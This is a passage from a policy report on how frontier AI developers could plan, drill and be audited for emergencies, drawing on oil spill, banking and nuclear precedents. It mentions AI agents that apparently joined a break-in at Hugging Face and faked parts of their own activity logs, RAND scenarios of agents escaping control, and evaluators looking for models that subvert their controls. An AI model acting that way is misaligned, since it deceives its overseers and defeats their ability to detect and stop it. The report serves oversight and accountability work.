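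CISA proposed its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for finalizing it. The date slipped to May 2026 after a backlash from industry (The Record, *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*). In July, the agency expected to finish in September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1. The rule was still pending on November 10, more than four and a half years after CIRCIA passed (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

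Covered organisations would have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believed it had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* explained in October that the final rule's text was not public and that companies could still lobby the White House. The disputed points included which organisations and incidents the rule would cover. The 2024 proposal would have required reports from most large companies in critical sectors, including information technology, which could cover a frontier developer. But the proposal concerned harm to the reporting company's own systems, so in a case like the Hugging Face break-in the duty would fall mainly on the victim.

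An AI law could face the same delay if it leaves all the difficult questions to an agency. The agency may produce better answers than the legislature would, but it may also take several years to produce any. SB 53 defines an incident poorly, but the legislature put the definition in the statute, and the duty began about three months after the governor signed the bill.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

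On April 20, 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had a 582-page regional spill response plan, which the federal offshore regulator had approved the previous summer.

That June, Associated Press journalists found that BP's plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, although none live there. The plan also named as an expert contact a sea turtle specialist who had died in 2005, four years before the date on the plan. A web address for an equipment supplier led to a Japanese shopping site. The presidential commission on the disaster found in 2011 that BP had copied wildlife material from government websites without checking whether it applied to the Gulf.

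These mistakes probably made little difference to the response. BP's estimate of how much oil it could collect was a more serious error. The worst case it considered was large enough, at 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the highest flow that government scientists later estimated for Macondo. But BP also stated that its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. According to the government's estimates, skimming collected about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels released. That is roughly 150,000 barrels over the whole response, less than a third of what BP had said the vessels could recover in one day.

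The way companies calculated the promised capacity is part of the explanation. Federal rules let an operator count 20% of each skimmer's manufacturer-rated throughput as its daily recovery capacity. This figure was easy to produce and check, but oil on the open sea spreads into thin patches that crews have to find before a skimmer can collect them. An AI developer could make a similar error by listing 12 people with the authority to stop a model without finding out how many would answer a call at night.

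At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers showed that ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had plans very similar to BP's. The same contractor had helped write all five, and some of the other companies' plans also mentioned walruses. ExxonMobil's chief executive conceded that the industry was not well equipped to deal with a spill of that size.

The offshore rules already required outside approval of response plans and regular exercises, including a yearly discussion exercise in which the team didn't know the scenario in advance. Neither the approval nor the exercises had exposed the false recovery figure. The Coast Guard, which would lead the government's response to a large spill, had no formal role in approving the plans. The presidential commission recommended that it and other agencies review them in future.

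### Living wills

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required large banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each bank must explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without bringing down other institutions or needing public money. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly find a plan "not credible", they set a deadline for fixing it. A bank that misses the deadline can face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth and activities, and after two more years the regulators can order it to sell parts of its business.

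On April 13, 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The banks had until October 1 to correct the deficiencies. The agencies published their reasons, which were practical. JPMorgan, for example, lacked an adequate way to estimate how much cash its main subsidiaries would need during a failure and to make sure they had it. Several banks had not explained clearly enough what would prompt their boards to act.

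In December the agencies found that four banks had corrected their deficiencies. Wells Fargo hadn't, so the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units and acquiring non-bank subsidiaries. The restrictions ended in April 2017, after a further revision.

The bank reviewers did better than the offshore regulator. They asked whether cash would be in the subsidiary that needed it when it was needed, and they could restrict a bank that had no answer. They also had staff who understood banks, and years to read successive drafts. But they were judging only documents and financial models. None of these eight banks has gone bankrupt since, so nobody knows how well the improved plans would work.

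### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's crisis plans came closer to a real test. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had reviewed them for years and had judged the emergency plan for the bank's Swiss business feasible. The plan for the whole group would have imposed losses on shareholders and converted certain debts into new capital while the bank stayed open.

In March 2023 customers withdrew their money so quickly that the bank was unlikely to survive another week. Over the weekend of March 18 and 19, the government, the central bank and FINMA instead arranged for rival UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion Swiss francs. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and the central bank made very large loans available. FINMA also ordered the bank to write off about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds.

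The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the emergency plan exactly would have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, by contrast considered resolution under the plan feasible in its October 2023 review and noted that the Swiss authorities had prepared to carry it out. But it identified several obstacles, including the lack of an adequate public source of emergency loans and uncertainty over how converting debts would work under foreign securities laws.

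The NRC's standard is that protective measures "can and will" be taken. BP could not do what its plan described, and the authorities chose not to use Credit Suisse's plan. They may have been right to prefer the merger, but having a plan did not commit them to using it when the consequences looked worse than those of an improvised rescue.

AI developers could run into this problem as more people come to depend on their models. A developer might be able to suspend a model within a minute, but if hospitals, airlines and payment companies all use it, an executive who has never seen the effects of a suspension may look for any alternative. The Financial Stability Board wanted authorities to have several workable options, and developers have the same reason to prepare partial measures.

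### How paper plans arise

BP's engineers knew how to drill in deep water and its lawyers knew what regulators wanted, so it is odd that the company presented a plan that a marine biologist could have discredited in an afternoon. The sociologist Lee Clarke had offered an explanation in *Mission Improbable* (1999), eleven years before the spill.

Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for emergency plans that cover events of which an organisation has little or no relevant experience, such as a very large oil spill or a nuclear war. Because nobody knows how to control such an event, the plan can't do much to guide a response. Its use is mainly symbolic, to reassure regulators, the public and often the organisation itself that experts can control the danger. Clarke didn't think planners were usually lying, since many believed what they wrote, partly because of the technical language they used.

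One of Clarke's cases was the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The pipeline company responsible for the initial response had an approved plan that called for equipment to arrive in about five hours. The barge meant to carry the equipment was awaiting repairs and had not been loaded, and it took roughly 14 hours to arrive. The industry had experience with small spills and had planned as though a large one differed only in scale. Clarke noticed similar comparisons at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, where the owner cited other kinds of evacuation to argue that people could safely leave the area around a reactor. The local county disagreed and refused to take part in emergency planning, and the finished plant never operated commercially.

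Clarke's theory explains BP's recovery figure well. Nobody had ever collected half a million barrels of oil a day at sea, so the company relied on a calculation instead of experience. The theory explains less well why the plan listed walruses among the Gulf's wildlife. Anyone could have checked which animals live there, and the mistake survived because nobody expected to use that page. Paper plans can therefore come from ignorance or from indifference. A careful reader can catch mistakes caused by indifference, but overcoming ignorance requires experiments, drills and records of real incidents.

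The bank and oil company examples also suggest how these plans get written and approved. A law requires a plan by a certain date. The company assigns it to a compliance department or a contractor, who starts from a plan that officials have already accepted. The official who receives it has limited time and a list of required headings, and approves the plan if each heading has something under it. Other companies then copy the approved text. After approval, anyone who points out a flaw creates work and legal risk for their employer, while ignoring it has no consequences unless there is an accident.

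Frontier AI closely fits Clarke's conditions. Companies have almost no experience of a serious loss of control, several audiences want reassurance about it, and California requires companies to describe their response but not to prove that it works. The process may already have begun with templates that combine the requirements of several laws, although a template can help a small company avoid leaving something out.

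This argument has limits. Clarke chose cases in which the plans were implausible or had failed, so his book can't show how common such plans are. He also accepted that organisations plan effectively for events they understand. And the living wills improved under pressure, which suggests that a symbolic plan can become useful if someone with authority keeps rejecting it.

### Whether tested plans work better

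There is limited evidence that drills improve real emergency responses, even though they are widely used. Serious accidents are rare, and no regulator randomly exempts some plants from exercises for comparison. No American nuclear plant has needed a large evacuation since the 1980 rules took effect, so the industry's long record of exercises is weak evidence of how a real evacuation would go.

There is some indirect evidence that an emergency plan can help in an emergency it wasn't written for. In December 1982 a chemical tank exploded at Taft, Louisiana, near the unfinished Waterford nuclear plant. Local officials used the evacuation plan they had prepared for the reactor to move about 17,000 people. The plan was useful because officials had already settled routes, contacts and responsibilities, none of which were specific to a radiation release. This is encouraging for AI, where the next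 emergency will probably not match the scenario in the plan.

Medicine has better data because its emergencies happen more often. Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder becomes stuck during birth and staff have only minutes to free it. A hospital in Bristol, England, introduced annual practical training for its midwives and doctors. The share of babies injured in these births fell from 9.3% before the training to 2.3% afterwards. A fall of three-quarters is hard to dismiss, although other improvements at the hospital may have contributed. The staff were practising one well-defined procedure, which is closer to revoking an AI agent's access than to managing a company-wide crisis.

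IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2022, which is closer in subject, found that organisations with an incident response team and a regularly tested plan had average breach costs $2.66 million lower than organisations with neither. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing, since companies that test their plans are also likely to have better security and more competent managers.

The Macondo offshore well stopped flowing only when engineers fitted it with a specially built cap. Companies afterwards built such caps in advance, and in July 2012 federal regulators had one lowered to the seabed in about 7,000 feet of water as an exercise. This showed that the equipment existed and that a crew could get it there, though not that it would seal a real blowout. The 2009 plan had contained no comparable evidence.

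Poor tests can do harm by giving people false confidence. Japan held nuclear drills every year before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but the parliamentary investigation concluded that they had become a formality and left out severe accidents and combined disasters. When an earthquake and tsunami struck together, the local emergency centre lost power and communications. It also lacked filters to keep out radioactive particles, and staff had to abandon it within days. A realistic exercise could have revealed these weaknesses beforehand, if the organisers had been willing to run one that might go badly.

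These cases provide stronger support for testing specific actions under difficult conditions than for exercises in general. They also suggest that a regulator should look at what changed after a test. A company that reports ten successful drills and no corrections may have an excellent plan, or it may have chosen easy drills.

### What transfers to AI developers

Nuclear plants, chemical plants and offshore oil rigs are fixed installations that regulators can inspect. Regulators can also withhold permission to run the nuclear plants and rigs. Frontier models are software, and American states don't license them. But much of what makes emergency rules work in the better-run industries doesn't depend on these advantages, such as limits on how long staff may delay, the duty to update contact lists and restrictions that follow a failed test.

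A less obvious difference is size and how easily a service can be replaced. When one reactor shuts down, other power stations can usually make up the lost supply. Customers who have built their work around a particular AI model may have no replacement ready, which could make its developer as reluctant to act as the Swiss authorities were.

| Feature of the other industries | What an AI law could borrow | What does not transfer |
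|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites | An up-to-date record of who hosts the model and who depends on it, in place of a map | A 10-mile planning zone. Victims may be in any country, and copies of downloaded weights may be anywhere |
| Known hazards | Set levels based on events staff can observe, which require them to declare an emergency within minutes | Tested estimates of how harm spreads. Engineers can model a plume of radiation, but nobody can yet do the same for an agent at large |
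| Long operating records | Deadlines for correcting the plan after each test, incident or change of staff | Confidence from years of safe running. A developer may replace a model within months |
| Licences that can be withdrawn | Limits on an agent's permissions until its developer passes a drill | The NRC's power to refuse a licence. American states have no such power over frontier models, and the EU can order a recall but doesn't approve the plan first |
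| Local authorities with their own plans | Named contacts, regular tests of the line and practice for officials | A county emergency manager who knows the plant and its neighbours |
| Substitutes during a shutdown | Smaller measures than a full shutdown, and advance arrangements for critical customers | The assumption that other suppliers can take over within hours |

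## Exercises, inspectors and auditors

If a law limited an agent's permissions until its developer passed a drill, someone outside the company would have to decide whether the drill was a fair test. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models rather than companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that the US and UK AI safety institutes and independent laboratories such as METR had tested its o3 model before release. But testing a model doesn't show whether the engineer on call knows how to switch it off.

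### Six ways to check a plan

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing steps, names of people who have left, no deputies | Whether anyone has read the plan or could carry it out |
| Staff interviews | Whether people on call know their powers, and what they fear would happen if they used them | How quickly they would act |
| Log inspection | How staff handled real alerts, whether monitors were running, who has access rights | Responses to emergencies that haven't happened yet |
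| Tabletop exercise | Disagreements about who decides, and decisions nobody had considered | Whether the controls work and how long each step takes |
| Announced drill | Whether controls and contacts work when everyone is ready | Whether staff would notice an incident, or cope with one at night |
| Unannounced drill | Detection, night cover and realistic response times | Behaviour in an emergency too costly or dangerous to stage |

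Document review is the cheapest method and a sensible place to start, because it can reveal some problems without a drill, such as a plan that names no deputies. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For an emergency plan, the inspector should choose interviewees from the on-call rota, since key employees probably know the plan better than the night shift does. The inspector could ask each person separately what they would do if an agent were deleting customers' records and the incident lead wasn't answering. If three engineers each give a different answer, the people who would use the plan don't know it well enough.

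Logs show what staff did when they weren't expecting an inspection. Without running an exercise, an inspector could have learned from OpenAI's June 2026 records that staff had traced an alert to the company's own agents and let the test continue. But the agents in the July incident faked parts of their own activity logs, so inspectors should also use records that an agent can't easily alter, such as a cloud provider's network and billing data.

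An announced drill is good for trying out a new control because engineers can watch for side effects, but it is a poor test of detection because everyone is already watching for an incident.

### RAND's simulated crises

The best-documented tabletop exercises on AI emergencies, RAND's Day After AGI exercises, test the US government rather than a developer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system that could match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025 and involved 50 players in all. Players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's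 control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on who they thought was responsible. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, which would require moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Stopping a rogue agent would require quick cooperation with China to lock down networks. In every run, players wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but they doubted the government could do this and didn't know what to disconnect first. They also said the country had neither a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems nor the means to carry one out.

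If the agents belonged to a developer, its staff could probably work out who was responsible faster than the government could. This ability is worth testing, because OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector could send a developer internet addresses from several incidents, some real and some invented, and measure how long the company takes to confirm or rule out that its own systems were involved. The test would cost little and wouldn't interrupt any service.

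RAND's results are evidence of what informed people thought the government lacked, but they don't measure how the government would perform. RAND lists current and former officials and policy analysts among the players, but no developers' staff. It also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with ready-made response plans for players to criticise, which would come closer to testing a plan.

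No frontier developer appears to have published the results of a drill of its emergency plan. OpenAI's 35-second figure for stopping a research model comes closest, but it covers only the time after someone gives the order to stop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on a recent embedded red-teaming exercise and on private information from several developers about how they monitor AI internally. The developers approved which of that information METR could disclose. Some developers may well hold good drills in private, but outsiders can't credit them for those drills without seeing the results.

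Governments have a similar gap. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response, learning from incidents and cross-border exercises were among the most evident weaknesses.

### A drill with measurable targets

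Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a developer could stop an agent that had escaped from a test. The inspector writes a simple script that imitates the agent. The script runs on the developer's real systems with an ordinary agent's permissions, but it can contact only a decoy server that the inspector owns. The server appears to belong to a small company and lists a security contact. The script copies a worthless file from it, then starts a second copy of itself at one of the developer's cloud providers.

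Two people at the developer who have no role in the response know about the drill and can stop it if a real emergency begins or a customer suffers. Any colleague who asks whether it is a drill is told to "treat it as real". The inspector picks the starting time at random from all the hours in a three-month period. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week's 168 hours, so about three-quarters of drills would start outside office hours.

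| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The script first contacts the decoy server | A person opens an incident | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Decide | A person opens an incident | Someone with authority orders a stop | 30 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Revoke access | Someone orders a stop | Neither copy can act any longer | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
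| Notify | A person opens an incident | The decoy company and the authorities' test line both have a usable warning | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |

The 30-minute target for deciding matches the limit OpenAI set after July for ruling out a false alert. A warning counts as usable if it describes what happened and what the recipient should do now, so "We are investigating an issue" would fail even if it arrived in five minutes.

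In the invented result, the developer took 91 minutes to stop both copies, against a combined target of 55. Detection took only 11 minutes, so buying a faster monitor wouldn't help much. Suppose the phone records show that the deputy spent 40 minutes trying to reach an executive, although the plan allowed him to act alone. The developer needs to find out why he didn't trust the plan. The logs might also show that engineers blocked the first copy in one minute, while the cloud provider took 25 minutes to confirm that the request was genuine. The developer would have to work with the provider to fix that delay. It could then repeat these two stages within a month rather than wait for the next full drill.

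Some drills should present harmless activity that looks alarming, such as a customer legitimately deleting a large archive. Otherwise a company could pass every drill by shutting down whatever triggered an alert. American nuclear exercises include scenarios with little or no release of radiation for a similar reason.

A scripted drill doesn't reduce the developer's sales, so it is a weak test of whether an executive would suspend a profitable model. An inspector could improve the test by having the deputy suspend the real model in one region for five minutes at a quiet hour, after warning critical customers. Nobody can safely rehearse a week-long worldwide shutdown, so evidence of what the company would do in one would have to come from past decisions and interviews.

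### How much ten clean drills prove

Suppose the developer corrects these faults and then passes ten drills in a row. If the drills are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence, as in the one-hour example. The table gives the chance of a perfect record, (1 − *p*)^10, for several true failure rates *p*.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all ten drills |
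|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 26% | 5% |

A plan that fails in one of every ten emergencies has about a one-in-three chance of passing ten drills in a row. Even after ten passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on a plan's failure rate is about 26%. Ten drills are too few to rule out a rate that high, but this doesn't mean that the plan probably fails that often. One failure in the ten raises the limit to about 39%, so an inspector has to count every drill, including any that the company called off halfway through.

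The calculation also assumes that the plan stays the same and that each drill is a separate test. Ten drills with the same scenario and the same engineer on call would be closer to one test than ten. At four drills a year, ten would take two and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model and some of the staff.

A regulator can learn more from the same drills if the developer records response times as well as passes and failures. If the next drill is comparable to the previous ten, the chance that it will be slower than all of them is one in eleven, or about 9%. If two developers each complete ten drills within a 55-minute target, a compliance report would list ten passes for both. But the regulator has more reason for confidence in a developer whose slowest response took 20 minutes than in one that took 54 minutes every time.

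### California's verifiers and auditors

Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that will affect who may check AI companies in California. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to develop application rules, approval criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The statute sets no date for approving the first one.

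The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report to the agency and legislature each year on its methods, funding and governance. It may redact trade secrets and security information from these reports, but must keep the full text for five years.

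The law doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier. A developer may still want to, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit done to an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive. An earlier version of the law would have set up a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without a published standard for emergency plans, a verifier could assess a plan by reviewing documents instead of running a night-time drill.

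AB 1405 regulates auditors more broadly. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry that the same agency must open by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must give the company a signed report and avoid financial or employment ties that would impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowers. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general.

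Legislators weakened one of the safeguards before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and join it days later, unless another independence rule prevented it.

Neither law requires anyone to test an emergency plan. The laws could still be useful if California later adopted an annual audit requirement like Illinois's, or if Congress passed one of the pending bills with audit clauses, because the state would already have a way to identify qualified auditors.

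### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies have moved faster than the states. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools.

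A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's six-week pilot concerns the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

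| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's verifiers | The company under assessment may pay market rates | The verifier, in its yearly report to the state | The law doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings | METR, and Anthropic has no veto |
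| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI pays no fee, but covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Transluce, but only about released models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about these terms. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI declined and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which also gets the full report. The terms ban publishing results about internal-only models. That would be a serious limit in a review of emergency plans, since the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal.

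OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics pointed out that the pilots fall short of this. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

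The restriction on conversations matters for an emergency plan because an engineer who ignored an overnight alert is unlikely to be on a list of approved contacts, and messages between colleagues may be the only record of why nobody stopped the test.

Supporters of embedding still have a good argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how it responds to concerning behaviour. Someone who visits only to test a finished model can't see either. The published scopes at OpenAI include monitoring, the first stage of an emergency response, but don't mention drills, so the assessors could finish their work without learning how long the company takes to warn a victim.

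### A government inspectorate

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate in September for mandatory audits. Its later paper, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that federal examiners inspect every company that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. A standing team would examine each company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Incident reports and whistleblowers could trigger additional examinations.

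ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its safety framework and checking whether the framework is good enough to meet federal standards. Private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but the government would never delegate the decision about whether a framework is adequate. This distinction is useful for emergency plans. A private auditor can test whether a company revokes access within four hours, as it promised, but the government should decide whether four hours is acceptable.

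The change would happen in three phases, separately for each type of risk. At first, government examiners would do all the work. Once enough accredited verifiers existed, each developer would choose one to examine it alongside the government. In the last phase, two verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. The government would permanently keep doing some examinations to check the quality of the verifiers' work.

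The blueprint doesn't specifically call for drills. Its examiners could still hold them if the federal standards required a working emergency plan.

### Capture

An inspector or auditor is captured when it begins to serve the interests of the company it checks. Private auditors are vulnerable to capture because the company pays them and can hire someone else next year. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop a developer from looking for an auditor with easier drills.

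Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. ARI's proposal includes similar measures. It would pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer, and require rotation.

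Embedded evaluators depend on the company for access, even if they take no fee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Dario Amodei had compared the arrangement to supervisors inside banks, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law.

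METR's record since then is a partial reply. It published two reviews that criticised Anthropic's risk report, and one of them corrected an impression the public version had given. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Evaluators afraid of offending their host would probably have let this pass. METR's willingness to publish doesn't answer the point about authority, though, because it can't order another drill after reporting that one went badly.

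Free resources also create dependence. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a page from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used was from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR might have managed without the gift, since it later announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, but a smaller evaluator probably couldn't have.

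Government inspectors can be captured too, especially if they hope to work for the companies later. People already move easily between organisations in this field. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote, one is now at Cal OES, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. ARI would restrict such moves for government examiners and private verifiers, though a strict rule could deter some of the few qualified people.

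### Shortage of expertise

RAND's players observed that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and ARI concedes that there is no healthy market of independent verifiers. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect its reviews of both companies. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

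ARI thinks that the government could hire enough experts if Congress gave it dedicated funding and special authority over pay, perhaps through a national laboratory. It expects the growing number of developers, models and types of risk to be a larger problem than hiring. Limited initial protection from liability might also help a market of verifiers develop, but ARI would want it withdrawn once the public relied on the verifiers' findings.

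The shortage of qualified people is less serious for emergency plans than for most AI safety work. A good security engineer could design the drill with the decoy server, and banks, hospitals and power companies already employ people who run similar exercises. An overseer could start with these people and borrow AI specialists to write the scenarios.

### Security

Each person with access to a frontier developer's systems is another target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information, but the outcome might be worse if an evaluator kept a developer's secrets on its own computers.

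The usual way to protect secrets during an inspection is to keep them inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have evaluators work on site with company equipment, and OpenAI screens Transluce's staff. California's agency must consider lapses in cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend a verifier. An inspector of emergency plans also needs less information than other evaluators, since timing a response requires alert records, access lists and call logs but not a copy of the model's weights.

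A report on a failed drill can help an attacker, for example by revealing that nobody answers the phone on Sundays. OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a gap in monitoring, but a company could use the same principle to delay embarrassing news indefinitely. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is a better starting point because it gives developers early warning of specific security flaws that they can fix, and treats most problems with a model's behaviour separately. An inspector could similarly immediately publish the times recorded in the drill and withhold the details of a weakness for a fixed period, such as 60 days.

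### Minimum powers and staff

None of the three models is sufficient alone. Embedded evaluators see the most but can't compel anything, and private verifiers can add staff but shouldn't set the standard. Whoever runs the drills, a public body would need at least these powers:

- to start an unannounced drill at any hour, after agreeing safety limits with the company but not the date;
- to read alert logs, access lists, on-call rotas and the results of earlier drills, including failed ones;
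- to interview any employee or contractor in private, without the company's approval;
- to publish the times and required corrections, with short delays for security;
- to order a repeat, and to restrict an agent's permissions until the developer passes.

The work would require a modest staff. Suppose the law covers five developers and each faces four full drills a year. If three people spend three weeks planning, running and writing up each drill, the drills take 180 person-weeks a year, or about four full-time staff. One resident examiner at each developer, two security engineers, a lawyer and a manager would bring the total to 13. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $3.9 million a year. For comparison, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an early version of the auditor programme would cost $5 million to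 $10 million a year to run.

Those 13 people would have to share a night rota so that someone can answer if a developer's drill includes a 3 a.m. call to the authorities.

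## How a written plan exposes a developer to scrutiny

An inspector who times a drill needs a target to compare the result with, and the obvious one is in the developer's own plan. Others can make the same comparison after an incident. If a developer wrote that it could stop any model within an hour and stopping one took three, an attorney general can allege a broken commitment and a victim's lawyer can allege carelessness.

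### Fines

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The fines cover four kinds of violation: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement that the law prohibits, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Because a developer can be fined for not following its own framework, Kodama and Chen tell laboratory staff that the commitments in a framework are legally binding.

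SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for breaking either duty.

California's maximum fine is small for the companies its law covers. The EU's is much larger, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares a company at California's revenue threshold with a hypothetical larger one.

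| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | 0.2%, or about 18 hours of revenue | 0.005%, or about 26 minutes of revenue |
| New York, repeat violation: $3 million | 0.6%, or about two days | 0.015%, or about 79 minutes |
| EU | €15 million (about $17 million), or about 13 days | $600 million, or about 11 days |

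New York's legislature originally passed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a briefing by the law firm ZwillGen. The final maximum for repeat violations is $3 million.

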